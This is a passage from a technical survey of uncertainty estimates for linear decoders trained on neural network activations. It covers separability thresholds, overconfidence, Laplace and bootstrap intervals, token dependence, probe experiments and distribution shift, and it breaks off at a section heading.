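Take n activations in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, and label each one by a coin flip. In 1965 Thomas Cover showed that some weight vector classifies all of them correctly with probability

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is the chance that n − 1 coin flips give fewer than d heads. It equals 1 when n is at most d and exactly one half when n = 2d. At d = 4,096, the probability falls sharply from about 98% with 8,000 labels to 50% with 8,192 and about 1% with 8,400. With fewer than 2d labels, the unpenalised logistic fit usually doesn't exist, because scaling up a separating weight vector always improves the likelihood.

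Real labels are separable for longer, since they depend on the activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derive the threshold for Gaussian inputs and labels from a logistic model. If both labels are equally common, the unpenalised fit exists when d/n is below

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[(tV-Z)_+^2\big]$$

and fails to exist when d/n is above it. Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $V$ is the standardised true logit multiplied by the label (coded as +1 or −1), and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Without any signal the minimum is 1/2, which is Cover's result. If the true logits have a variance of 5, it is about 0.33, so a 4,096-dimensional decoder needs roughly 12,500 labels. As the signal grows without limit, the threshold for d/n falls to zero. A property that a linear decoder can read almost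 perfectly may therefore stay separable however many labels one could realistically collect.

Unbalanced labels have a similar effect. When 90% of the labels are positive and unrelated to the inputs, the threshold is d/n = 0.255, which means about 16,000 labels at d = 4,096. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found that the fit existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

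The threshold doesn't depend on how the variance is distributed across directions, as long as every direction has some. If a weight vector separates the labels, another one will separate them after any invertible linear map of the activations, so shrinking the variance of most dimensions leaves the labels just as separable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the phase transition from Gaussian to elliptical inputs, whose density is constant on ellipsoids but can have heavier tails, and to other models for yes/no labels.

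### Bias and excess variance

Even with enough labels for the unpenalised fit to exist, its weights are too large and vary more than classical theory predicts. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, study a case with 4,000 examples, 800 dimensions and true logits with a variance of 5. This gives five labels per dimension, which is within common rules of thumb, but the fitted weights scatter around 1.5 times their true values. A true logit of 2 (probability 0.88) therefore becomes, on average, a logit of 3 (probability 0.95). The estimate of a weight whose true value is zero has a standard deviation of about 4.75 over repeated datasets, whereas the classical formula gives 2.66.

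The classical formula inverts the expected curvature of the loss at the true weights. A Laplace approximation without a prior uses the curvature at the fitted weights instead, as standard statistical software does. This gives somewhat larger values because inflated logits flatten the loss. Even so, the software's standard error for one such weight never reached 4.5 in 10,000 simulated datasets.

These figures also determine the error of the logit at a new input. The noise in the weights contributes a standard deviation of 2.1 and the inflation contributes 1.1, which combine in quadrature to 2.4. The true logits have a standard deviation of only 2.2. A nominal 95% interval with the classical width covers the true logit for about two thirds of new inputs.

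With ten labels per dimension, the inflation falls to 1.17. The bias and the excess variance disappear as d/n goes to zero and grow with the strength of the signal. A decoder for an easily read property therefore needs more labels before one can trust the classical widths.

### Overconfident probabilities

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and labels are plentiful. For any $p$ above 0.5, among inputs to which the decoder assigns probability $p$, the true frequency of positive labels is lower than $p$. When the number of labels per dimension, $n/d$, is large, the gap between $p$ and the true frequency is proportional to $d/n$.

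For standard normal inputs, the true frequency has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[s\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right].$$

Here $w_\star$ is the true weight vector, $\theta$ is the angle between it and the fitted vector, and $Z$ is again standard normal. If the fitted vector is too long, the first term shrinks the logit. If it points in a slightly wrong direction, the second term adds uncertainty, which pulls the average towards one half.

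In Sur and Candès's example, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.84, and the fitted logits have a standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 2.2 for the true logits. With these values, the label is positive about 70% of the time when the decoder outputs 0.9 and about 85% of the time when it outputs 0.99.

The proof relies on the logistic curve flattening above zero. Bai and colleagues construct another curve for which the fit is slightly underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. They also fitted a logistic classifier to the raw pixels (3,072 features) of 25,000 photographs in five classes, and it too was overconfident. The overconfidence was milder with the real labels than with artificial ones drawn from a fitted logistic model, so using a logistic model for labels that don't follow one didn't increase overconfidence in this case.

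Decoders normally have an L2 penalty, which generally reduces overconfidence as long as it shortens the weight vector without turning it far from the true one. How well this works depends on how the penalty is chosen. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) compares a penalty chosen for accuracy with one chosen for held-out log loss. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a probit model, whose curve differs slightly from the logistic. The two penalties give nearly the same accuracy, but in most settings the one chosen for accuracy leaves the classifier much more overconfident. When labels are scarce, the penalty chosen for log loss makes it mildly underconfident.

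### Bayesian probabilities and the Laplace approximation

The same paper proves that averaging over the exact posterior gives perfectly calibrated probabilities at any label ratio, if the prior and noise level match those that generated the data. This holds on average over targets drawn from the prior. In high dimensions it also holds for almost every individual target, because the calibration depends on the target only through summary quantities, such as its length, that hardly vary between draws.

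A Laplace approximation doesn't have this guarantee. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies a logistic classifier on random features, which are the outputs of an untrained layer of a neural network. The study keeps two labels per input dimension and varies the number of features, and therefore the number of weights. With almost no penalty on the weights, the classifier's overconfidence peaks when it has just enough weights to separate the labels, and its confidence there is unrelated to the true probabilities.

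Moderation, the step that pulls Laplace probabilities towards 0.5, helps in this model when the penalty is almost zero or is tuned for accuracy, because the plug-in probabilities are then too extreme. When the penalty is tuned for the log loss of the plug-in predictions, the classifier is already well calibrated, and moderation makes it underconfident. This is probably because the tuned penalty has already shrunk the logits to allow for uncertain weights, and moderation shrinks them again. Tuning the penalty on the moderated probabilities would avoid shrinking them twice.

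Clarté and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation does not reliably control calibration. Their comparison relies on a formula they derive heuristically for the curvature at the fitted weights. The exact posterior, with a penalty chosen using the evidence, was the best calibrated of the practical methods. Temperature scaling came close, with a calibration error of around 0.1 percentage points.

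The setting favors temperature scaling, however. Gaussian inputs in high dimensions all have nearly the same length and no special direction relative to the training data, so the logit variance is almost the same for every new input. Moderation then divides all logits by nearly the same constant, as temperature scaling does with a constant chosen from held-out labels. These results therefore test whether a method's uncertainty is the right size on familiar inputs, but not whether it rises on unfamiliar ones.

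### Resampled decoders

Two kinds of bootstrap are common in regression. The pair bootstrap redraws whole examples, as in the bootstrap ensembles described earlier. The residual bootstrap keeps the activations and generates new labels by adding noise to the fitted model's predictions. It estimates the variance of this noise from the fit's errors. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, show that for high-dimensional unpenalised regression with n above d, the pair bootstrap gives intervals that are too wide and the residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow.

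*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for Gaussian inputs that give the size of both errors. Its results section reports El Karoui and Purdom's finding correctly, but its literature review reverses the directions of the errors. With two labels per dimension, the residual bootstrap gives half the true variance, because the fit absorbs half of the noise, which makes the residuals too small. The pair bootstrap gives about 2.9 times the true variance, because each resample contains only 63% of the distinct examples, which is barely more than the number of dimensions.

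The pair bootstrap and the residual bootstrap both become accurate as the label ratio n/d grows. For ridge regression, the true variance falls in proportion to d/n, the error of the residual bootstrap to its square, and the error of the pair bootstrap to its cube. When n is below d, neither bootstrap converges to the right variance, even with the best penalty, and neither does subsampling, which fits each decoder to a random part of the data. Clarté and colleagues find that a good penalty reduces the errors, and that logistic regression behaves much like ridge regression.

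The table is for a ridge decoder with one label for every ten dimensions, or about 410 labels at d = 4,096, where the property's predictable part and its noise each have a variance of 1 and the penalty is optimal. It lists the standard deviation that each calculation assigns to the prediction at a new input, and how often the resulting 95% interval contains the target.

| Basis of the interval | Standard deviation | Coverage |
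|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.98 | 95% |
| True variability over new datasets | 0.22 | 34% |
| Pair bootstrap | 0.13 | 20% |

The pair bootstrap underestimates how much the decoder would change with new data, but correcting that would raise coverage only to about a third, because most of the decoder's error is bias. With so few labels, the penalty keeps the weights close to zero in every repetition, so methods that measure only the variability of the fit cannot detect this bias. The posterior accounts for it because the prior specifies how large the weights are likely to be, and the 95% coverage depends on the prior being correct.

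### How many dimensions count

Laplace needs still more labels to approximate the whole posterior accurately. Sur and Candès cite earlier work in which the classical normal approximation to the fitted weights holds if d²/n goes to zero. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, proves that Laplace approximations in general also need n to be much larger than d². At d = 4,096, d² is 16.8 million. This requirement covers every joint statement about the weights, and the interval for a single logit can be accurate with far fewer labels.

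*Dimension Free Non-asymptotic Bounds on the Accuracy of High Dimensional Laplace Approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) replaces the dimension $d$ with an effective dimension, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$, which is the same as MacKay's effective number of parameters, $\gamma$. A direction counts fully toward $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ if the labels determine its weight and hardly at all if the prior does.

The effective dimension matters because the variance of real activations is concentrated in a few directions, whereas much of the theory assumes that it is equal in all directions. Suppose a ridge decoder is trained on 400 labelled activations with 4,096 dimensions, a total activation variance of 4,096 and a noise variance of 1. The table compares the case where the activation variance is spread evenly with the case where 95% of it is in ten directions.

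| Activation variance | $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$, prior precision 1 | Prior precision 1,000 | Prior precision 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 400 | 316 | 114 |
| 95% in ten directions | 398 | 75 | 17 |

With a prior precision of 1, concentration makes almost no difference. Each of the other 4,086 directions has little variance, but together they give every example its own component, which a weakly penalized decoder can use to fit that example's label. The decoder then has about one label per effective dimension. With a prior precision of 10,000, the concentrated activations give it 23 labels per effective dimension. The square of the effective dimension is then about 300, which is less than the number of labels, but not by enough for a bound like Spokoiny's to guarantee much. In a logistic decoder, each example contributes at most a quarter as much curvature, so a somewhat weaker prior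 has the same effect.

A low effective dimension makes the posterior easier to approximate but doesn't make it correct. A prior precision of 10,000 gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 0.01, and 400 labels provide little evidence about whether that scale is right outside the ten main directions. If the property depends on a low-variance direction, the decoder will fail to learn that dependence, and its intervals will be too narrow for inputs that differ along that direction.

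The theory assumes Gaussian features but seems to hold for some others too. Sur and Candès repeated their simulation with features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic markers do, and found the same inflation of the weights. They expect the theory to hold for independent features with sufficiently light tails. For features from trained networks, Clarté and colleagues describe the equivalence to Gaussian inputs as a conjecture. Activations can violate the Gaussian assumption, for example if a few dimensions take extreme values or the statements form separate clusters by topic.

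The assumption that the model is correct is less plausible. In the probit study, fitting a logistic curve to probit labels left a small calibration error of about 0.001 that didn't vanish with more labels. The error could be much larger for a property that is nonlinear in the activations.

### Many tokens, few prompts

All these results also assume independent examples. Decoders trained on every token of a prompt violate this assumption badly, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and often share a label.

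Suppose each of 400 prompts contributes 100 tokens, and one averages some quantity, such as the decoder's error, over all 40,000 tokens. If any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$1+(100-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent tokens. At $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is 50.5, so treating the tokens as independent understates the standard deviation about sevenfold. For this average, the 40,000 tokens are worth about 790 independent ones. A decoder with 4,096 dimensions would appear to have nearly ten labels per dimension but would have about 0.2.

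The factor differs between weights. For a regression weight it is roughly $1+99\rho_x\rho_e$, where $\rho_x$ is the within-prompt correlation of the activation along that weight's direction and $\rho_e$ is the within-prompt correlation of the label errors. If both are 0.5, the usual formula gives a standard deviation about five times too small. If the activation varies independently from token to token, the formula is about right. The error is therefore largest for directions that encode something about the whole prompt, such as its topic or whether it is deceptive.

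Using more tokens per prompt can also make a decoder's weights seem more certain than the labels justify. With one token from each of 400 prompts, the posterior keeps its prior width in at least 3,696 of the 4,096 directions. The full 40,000 tokens may cover all 4,096, and a Laplace approximation that treats them as independent then narrows the interval in every direction. If all the tokens in a prompt share one label, however, there are still only 400 separate labels.

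A bootstrap can account for this structure by resampling prompts instead of tokens. Each resample draws 400 prompts with replacement and includes all the tokens from each one. The spread of the fitted decoders then reflects how much they would change with different prompts. This handles the dependence between tokens from the same prompt, but the bootstrap still fails when there are few labels per dimension, and 400 prompts is few.

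Methods that use the likelihood need a different correction. For a fitted logistic decoder, one can add up the gradients within each prompt, $g_k=\sum_{i\in k}(y_i-p_i)x_i$, and replace the Laplace covariance $L^{-1}$ with

$$L^{-1}\Big(\sum_k g_kg_k^\top\Big)L^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this a cluster-robust or "sandwich" covariance. If the tokens of a prompt push the weights in the same direction, their gradients add up and the variance grows. The formula approximates the bootstrap over prompts and, like the bootstrap, assigns almost no variance to directions that the prompts barely cover, where $L^{-1}$ would have kept the prior variance.

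Dividing the log likelihood by the variance factor preserves the prior's contribution. With a factor of 50.5, each token adds about 2% of its usual precision, and unseen directions keep a variance of $1/\lambda$. The correction also works for variational Bayes. It makes the penalty 50.5 times as strong relative to the labels, so one has to choose $\lambda$ again. But a single factor can't be right for every direction. A more detailed model gives each prompt its own random offset in the logit, so the posterior can separate what a prompt's tokens share from what varies between them.

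Prompts themselves may not be independent, for example if they share a template or topic. The bootstrap should then resample the largest groups that share errors, and there may be very few of them. A bootstrap over the six topics of Bürger and colleagues has only 462 distinct resamples, each of which leaves out two topics on average. Its intervals would be rough, but treating statements within a topic as independent would ignore how much the decoder depends on which six topics the researchers chose.

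## Experiments with few labelled activations

To check an interval, an experimenter has to know the value it should contain. Wang and colleagues came close to knowing this value by flipping a known share of the labels on artificial images. Other researchers have measured how much a decoder's weights change between samples, or tested whether a posterior over regression weights improves predictions.

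### A Gaussian process that is also a linear decoder

The probe of Wang and colleagues starts with a Beta(ε, ε) prior over the probability that an input has the property. Their experiments on artificial images use ε = 0.1, which puts most of the prior's mass near 0 and 1 and so assumes that most inputs clearly have the property or clearly lack it. A positive label adds a constant $s$, called the strength, to the first parameter, and a negative label adds it to the second. They set $s = 5$.

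The method uses Gaussian processes to carry information from one activation to another. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a kernel function giving the covariance for each pair of inputs. A Beta variable is $t_\alpha/(t_\alpha+t_\beta)$ for two independent Gamma variables. Wang and colleagues approximate the logarithm of each Gamma variable with a Gaussian, so the logit becomes the difference between two Gaussian processes, $f = f_\alpha - f_\beta$. Each label then acts as a noisy measurement of both functions. With their settings, a positive label measures $f_\alpha$ as 1.54 with noise variance 0.18 and $f_\beta$ as −3.50 with noise variance 2.40. For a negative label, the values and variances are swapped. Because the prior and the measurement noise are both Gaussian, the posterior has a closed form.

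The kernel is a constant times the cosine similarity between two activations, after appending a 1 to each for the intercept. The probe is therefore a linear decoder with a Gaussian prior on its weights, applied to activations rescaled to the same length. With no labels, every input has a logit variance of 4.80, and the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0.01 to 0.99. Multiplying an activation by 1,000 barely changes the logit, so the probe doesn't grow more confident far from the data as an ordinary logistic decoder does. The interval also can't become wider than it was under the prior.

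Wang and colleagues illustrate the updating with photographs and the image model CoCa. After one positive example, a rabbit, the probe gives another rabbit a 0.96 probability of being positive. Adding a dog as a negative example lowers this to 0.60, and adding a further rabbit labelled negative lowers it to 0.37.

A larger strength $s$ narrows the intervals. If the same activation receives ten labels, five of each kind, the exact Bayesian update ($s = 1$) gives the probability a standard deviation of 0.15. With $s = 5$, each label counts as five, and the standard deviation falls to 0.07.

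The Gaussian approximation also biases the probe on fuzzy properties. If 75% of the labels at one activation are positive, the probe's probability converges to 0.69 as labels accumulate, because the probe averages the measurements on a logarithmic scale. The interval keeps narrowing around 0.69, and from about 40 labels on, a typical interval excludes 0.75.

### Flipped labels

For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images that vary in the colours of the floor, wall and object and in the object's shape, size and orientation. They trained one image classifier on all of these properties except orientation, another on shape and size, and a third on colour. They then used probes to predict colour (warm or cool), shape or size from the classifiers' activations.

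With correct labels, the Gaussian process probe and an ordinary linear probe ranked images about equally well, and ten labels were enough for colour. Both probes could also decode colour from the classifier trained on shape and size, presumably because only colour separates an object from its background.

The researchers created fuzzy properties by randomly changing positive labels to negative, so that each positive label stayed positive with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The correct probability is therefore known for any image that has the property. They compared their probe with an ensemble of 100 logistic probes, each trained on a bootstrap resample of the labels.

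With a survival probability of 0.5, the Gaussian process probe's predictions concentrated around 0.5 as its certainty grew. With 8 or more labels, the bootstrap ensemble gave extreme probabilities, about half of them above 0.8 and half below 0.2. Their average is roughly right, but they are wrong for almost every image. The ensemble's members agreed on these probabilities, so its estimates of the uncertainty from fuzzy labels and from a lack of data were both low. With fewer labels than dimensions, each probe can fit its resample perfectly, including the flipped labels, and the resamples share most of their examples.

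The ensemble also looked more certain with 2 labels than with more. This may be because a logistic probe needs both a positive and a negative example. If the program discards resamples that contain only one class, every remaining resample of two labels contains the same two examples, so all 100 probes are identical.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the posterior. The Gaussian process probe has a high noise variance built in, and a stronger L2 penalty would also have made the bootstrapped probes less extreme.

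The main score was the correlation between the predicted and correct probabilities, and the Gaussian process probe scored higher at every number of labels. However, a correlation can't detect the bias described above. With unlimited labels at one activation, the probe would give 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.99 for the four survival probabilities, and these values correlate at 0.99 with the correct ones.

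AUROC, which measures only ranking, is an even poorer guide to the probabilities. When only a quarter of the positive labels were left unflipped, the Gaussian process probe's AUROC against the original labels was still almost 1, but its accuracy was about 0.5 because it correctly gave most positive images a probability below one half.

### Unfamiliar images

The probe's logit variance detected unfamiliar images in tests on 3D Shapes and on ten pairs of animal classes, such as dogs and snakes. For the animals, Wang and colleagues took activations from CoCa and from ResNet-50, an image classifier. The variance needed few labels and performed better than a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the training activations relative to their covariance. The researchers suggest that the Mahalanobis score did worse because the covariance estimate is degenerate when there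 are fewer labels than dimensions.

A probe that separates dogs from snakes is much more likely to receive a photograph of a horse than the random noise used in these tests. The photograph's activation may lie mostly in directions that the labelled activations already cover, so the variance could stay low for the horse even if it is high for noise.

### How much a concept direction varies

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear decoder that separates examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from randomly chosen inputs. Random inputs are easy to obtain, but concept examples are scarce. Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 per concept on average. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study how much the vector changes between different random sets of N inputs when the concept examples stay fixed.

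For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, they prove that

$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the fitted vector and $\beta_\infty$ its limit. The variance of the vector, summed over all its entries, therefore falls in proportion to 1/N. The proof assumes that the vector has a limit, that the random activations surround the average concept activation in every direction, and that extreme activations are rare. It also requires the intercept to fall at a rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the two classes.

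Wenkmann and Garreau tested image, text, tabular and multimodal models, varying the number of random inputs, N, from 10 to 300. At each N they trained 50 vectors and measured their variance, then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the results. For one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve was 7.71/N + 0.10, which falls about sevenfold between N = 10 and N = 300, compared with thirtyfold for a pure 1/N law. For a layer of a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, the curve falls only fourfold. Subtracting the average random activation from the average concept activation, without training a classifier, came closest to the predicted rate, with a 21-fold drop for the ResNet-50 layer. Wenkmann and Garreau expect some settings to converge slowly, because the theory describes the limit of large N.

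Even a perfect 1/N law would not cover the scarce labels. For the difference of two averages, the total sampling variance is

$$\frac{V_c}{n}+\frac{V_r}{N},$$

where $n$ is the number of concept examples and $V_c$ and $V_r$ are the variances of the concept and random activations, each summed over all dimensions. If these variances are equal, 50 concept examples and 300 random inputs give a total in which 86% comes from the concept examples. Redrawing only the random inputs misses this part, so an interval based on it would be less than half as wide as it should be. With unlimited random inputs, its width would be zero.

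Wenkmann and Garreau found another kind of instability in TCAV scores. A TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept vector raises the classifier's logit for that class. In most settings, the variance of the score stopped falling as N grew, even though the vector became more stable. They attribute this to inputs for which the step barely changes the logit, because a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of the effect. Averaging the score over several independent draws reduces the variance. A decoder's yes/no output has the same problem when its logit is close to zero, and an interval around the logit would reveal it.

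### Uncertain concepts as inputs

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) pass the uncertainty about concepts on to a second linear model, which predicts a classifier's logit from scores for a list of concepts. The linear model's weights measure each concept's importance. The scores come from CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so the method needs no concept labels.

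For each image and concept, the method computes a score and an error:

$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha,\qquad e = \sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between CLIP's representations of the image and the name of the concept. The angle $\alpha$ measures how badly the best linear function of the classifier's activations reproduces CLIP's scores for that concept. If the classifier encodes the concept perfectly, $\alpha$ and the error are zero. Piratla and colleagues also repeated the estimation several times and used the spread as the error, but found this a poor measure of uncertainty.

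The weight of concept $k$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau/\bar e_k^2$, where $\bar e_k$ is the concept's average error and $\tau$ a constant fitted to the data. A concept with twice the average error therefore has a quarter of the prior variance. The weight posterior is Gaussian with covariance

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}M^\top M+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{diag}(\bar e_k^2)\Big)^{-1},$$

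where the rows of $M$ contain the concept scores for each image. This is the ridge posterior with a separate prior precision for every weight.

Piratla and colleagues analyse a case with one relevant concept and many irrelevant concepts whose vectors are noisy. Ordinary least squares gives the relevant concept a weight of 1 and the irrelevant ones random weights around zero. If these random weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the relevant concept has a 98% chance of having the largest weight with one irrelevant concept, but only a 10% chance with a hundred. The error-dependent prior shrinks the weights of the noisy concepts towards zero.

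This improves the ranking of concepts but can make the intervals misleading. If the images contain no information about a concept's weight, the posterior variance equals the prior variance, $\tau/\bar e_k^2$. The concept with the largest measurement error then gets the narrowest interval around zero, although the data provide no evidence that it is unimportant.

### A posterior that made no visible difference

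Dakhmouche and colleagues call their layer-by-layer regressions Bayesian Linear Lens. For each layer of a language model, they fit one regression on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. A sparse logistic regression then combines up to 100 of the resulting likelihoods or likelihood ratios to estimate whether a new answer is right.

The natural baseline is the probability that the language model assigns to its answer. The table shows AUROC for detecting correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Every row below the first combines the method with this baseline and uses activations at the answer token. The last three rows use likelihood ratios.

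| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Bayesian ridge | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| Regression without a posterior | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
| Separate Gaussian for each activation | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The Bayesian version improves on the model's own probability, most clearly for Qwen3-8B, but the non-Bayesian versions do too. The simplest of these, which ignores the previous layer and fits a separate Gaussian to each activation, does as well as the Bayesian version. Dakhmouche and colleagues call the success of the non-Bayesian versions surprising. The gains seem to come from the activations and the sparse regression that selects among them.

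The posterior hardly mattered because the training set was so large. In ridge regression with K weights and n training examples, uncertainty about the weights increases the predictive variance by at most K/n of the noise variance, on average over inputs like the training data. The regressions used 16 directions of the previous layer, so even with 10,000 questions the increase would be less than 0.2%. With 40 questions it could be as much as 40%, so these results don't rule out a benefit when labels are few.

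### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) compares Bayesian logistic regression, last-layer Laplace, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on a single scale. Each method produces a set of predicted probabilities for an input, one from each sampled model. Hoarau calls a method epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions, the variance of these predictions equals their mean squared distance from the true frequency of positive labels.

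Despite its name, this criterion doesn't test the width of an interval. Let $r$ be the true frequency, $\phi$ a sampled prediction and $\bar\phi$ the average prediction. Hoarau's own proof uses the identity

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\phi)^2\big]=(r-\bar\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi).$$

Subtracting the variance leaves $(r-\bar\phi)^2$, so the score depends only on how far the average prediction $\bar\phi$ is from the fraction of positive labels $r$. Suppose two ensemble members predict 0.5 and 0.9 for a group of inputs, and 80% of the labels are positive. The mean squared distance is 0.05 and the variance is 0.04, which gives a score of 0.01. If both members predict 0.7, the mean squared distance is 0.01 and the variance is zero, so the score is again 0.01. An ensemble of identical members would therefore get a perfect score of zero if its probabilities were well calibrated.

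In practice, Hoarau estimates the score by sorting inputs into groups with similar predictions. The members' disagreement then affects the result, because averaging the predictions over a group shrinks its variance. This effect depends on how coarse the groups are, and the estimate still involves no comparison of the intervals with a known target.

One of Hoarau's experiments resembles training an activation decoder. An auto-encoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, reduced each MNIST digit to 64 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to 256. Bayesian logistic regression then learned to separate each class from the other nine. The model is linear and the features are frozen, as in a decoder, although the features come from a small image network. The Laplace, ensemble and dropout models used the same features but resemble nonlinear decoders, because they had two hidden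 layers. Comparing them with the logistic regression therefore mixes the effect of the method with that of the architecture.

On the photographs, the epistemic calibration error was between 0.00 and 0.01 for Laplace, ensembles and dropout in all ten tasks. The ordinary calibration error differed more between methods, at 0.03 to 0.07 for Laplace and 0.01 to 0.02 for dropout. The epistemic measure shows less difference because it squares errors, so an error of 0.07 adds only about 0.005 to it.

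Bayesian logistic regression had the second-highest average error of the methods that the criterion was designed for, after random forests. This average reflects a single task, since the error was 0.24 for recognising trucks and 0.00 in the other nine tasks. The largest variance that a set of probabilities can have is 0.25, so an error of 0.24 suggests that the fit failed in the truck task. Hoarau attributes the high average to the method's linear decision boundary, but a general weakness of linear models should have appeared in the other nine tasks too.

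Hoarau also trained the methods on ten points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated, as expected when the best boundary is linear. The training set is small, but it has five labels per dimension, many more than most probes have. Hoarau varied the number of labels only for random forests, whose error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50.

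### Coverage for all four families

None of these experiments measures how coverage (how often an interval contains its target) changes with the number of labels for Laplace approximations, variational Bayes, dropout and ensembles on language model activations. Hoarau's comparison includes the most methods, but it leaves out variational Bayes and doesn't measure coverage. Wang and colleagues vary the number of labels and know the correct probabilities, but they use image models and compare only two ways of obtaining a distribution over decoders. Harrison and colleagues' film-review test uses language model activations and varies the number of labels, but it measures likelihood and calibration rather than coverage.

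Calibration can't replace coverage here, because a single yes/no label per input provides information only about the average predicted probability. Two methods with the same average fit that label equally well, even if their interval widths are very different. Testing the width requires either several labels per input or a good estimate of the target from another source. Lugoloobi and colleagues' repeated attempts at each problem provide several labels per input.

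An experimenter could use a large labelled dataset to test whether decoders fitted to few labels give wide enough intervals. Dakhmouche and colleagues used 99,842 questions, or about 24 labels per dimension for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. The experimenter could fit a decoder to all of them and treat its logits as the targets, then draw 200 random subsets of each size, say 100, 400 and 1,600 questions, fit all four kinds of decoder to each subset, and count how often their intervals contain the targets. With 200 subsets, the standard error of a coverage of 95% would be about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to detect intervals that are substantially too narrow.

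## Experiments on frozen features under distribution shift

A weight posterior depends only on the training data and the prior, so a decoder's interval can change between inputs only if the activation changes. The interval widens when the activation moves in directions where the training labels left the weights poorly determined. It does not widen when the relation between activations and the property changes, or when the network maps an unfamiliar input to an activation similar to those in the training data.

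### Shifts that the posterior can and cannot register

The ten-label decoder from the Laplace calculations becomes less certain when the input shifts from (1, 0), which always had label 1 in training, to (1, 3). With a prior precision of 1, its 95% logit interval widens from [0.36, 2.91] to [−4.4, 7.7], because the training labels gave no information about the second weight.

Suppose that new inputs still have the activation (1, 0) but usually have label 0. The interval still runs from 0.36 to 2.91, entirely on the wrong side of zero. With 1,000 labels from the original distribution, it would run from 4.5 to 6.0, so adding old labels makes the error worse.

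A change in how common the property is has a similar but milder effect. If the share of positive labels falls from 50% to 10%, and the activations within each class keep their distribution, the correct logit falls by log 9, or about 2.2, at every input. The interval does not move with it, and this mismatch arises even though every activation resembles the training data and every new label is correct.

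The interval also depends on the length of the activation. The activation (0.1, 0.5) lies mostly in the direction without training data, yet its interval, from −0.82 to 1.15, is narrower than the one at (1, 0). Its plug-in probability is 0.54, so the decoder is not confident about the label, but a detector that used only the logit variance would classify this input as more familiar than the training examples.

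### Feature collapse

Feature collapse means a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same activation. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the network keeps the first and replaces the second with zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 3) then both produce the activation (1, 0), and the decoder gives both the interval from 0.36 to 2.91. No method that works only from the activations can tell the two inputs apart, however it treats the decoder's weights.

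Collapse can also be partial. If the network divides the second number by 100, the input (1, 3) produces the activation (1, 0.03), whose second coordinate adds only 0.0009 to a logit variance of 0.42. Standardising the activations can restore the lost sensitivity. If the second coordinate takes the values 0.01 and −0.01 in training, regardless of the label, standardisation turns 0.03 into 3 and raises the logit variance at the unfamiliar input by about 3.8. This works only if the coordinate varies in the training data.

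Collapse is harmful only if the network discards a difference that matters for the label. If a language model produces the same activation for a statement and its Basque translation, a truth decoder should be equally confident about both.

### Decisions and rankings

Moderation does not change a binary decoder's decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so it cannot recover accuracy lost to a shift. It can, however, change how inputs rank. In the ten-label example, the plug-in probabilities are 0.84 at (1, 0) and 0.92 at (1.5, 3), and moderation lowers these to 0.82 and 0.75. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.9 would flag the second input using plug-in probabilities but not using moderated ones.

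An improvement in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 must therefore come from better-fitted weights, but an improvement in ranking is harder to interpret because it can come from the weights, the variance or both.

### A probit model with a closed-form update

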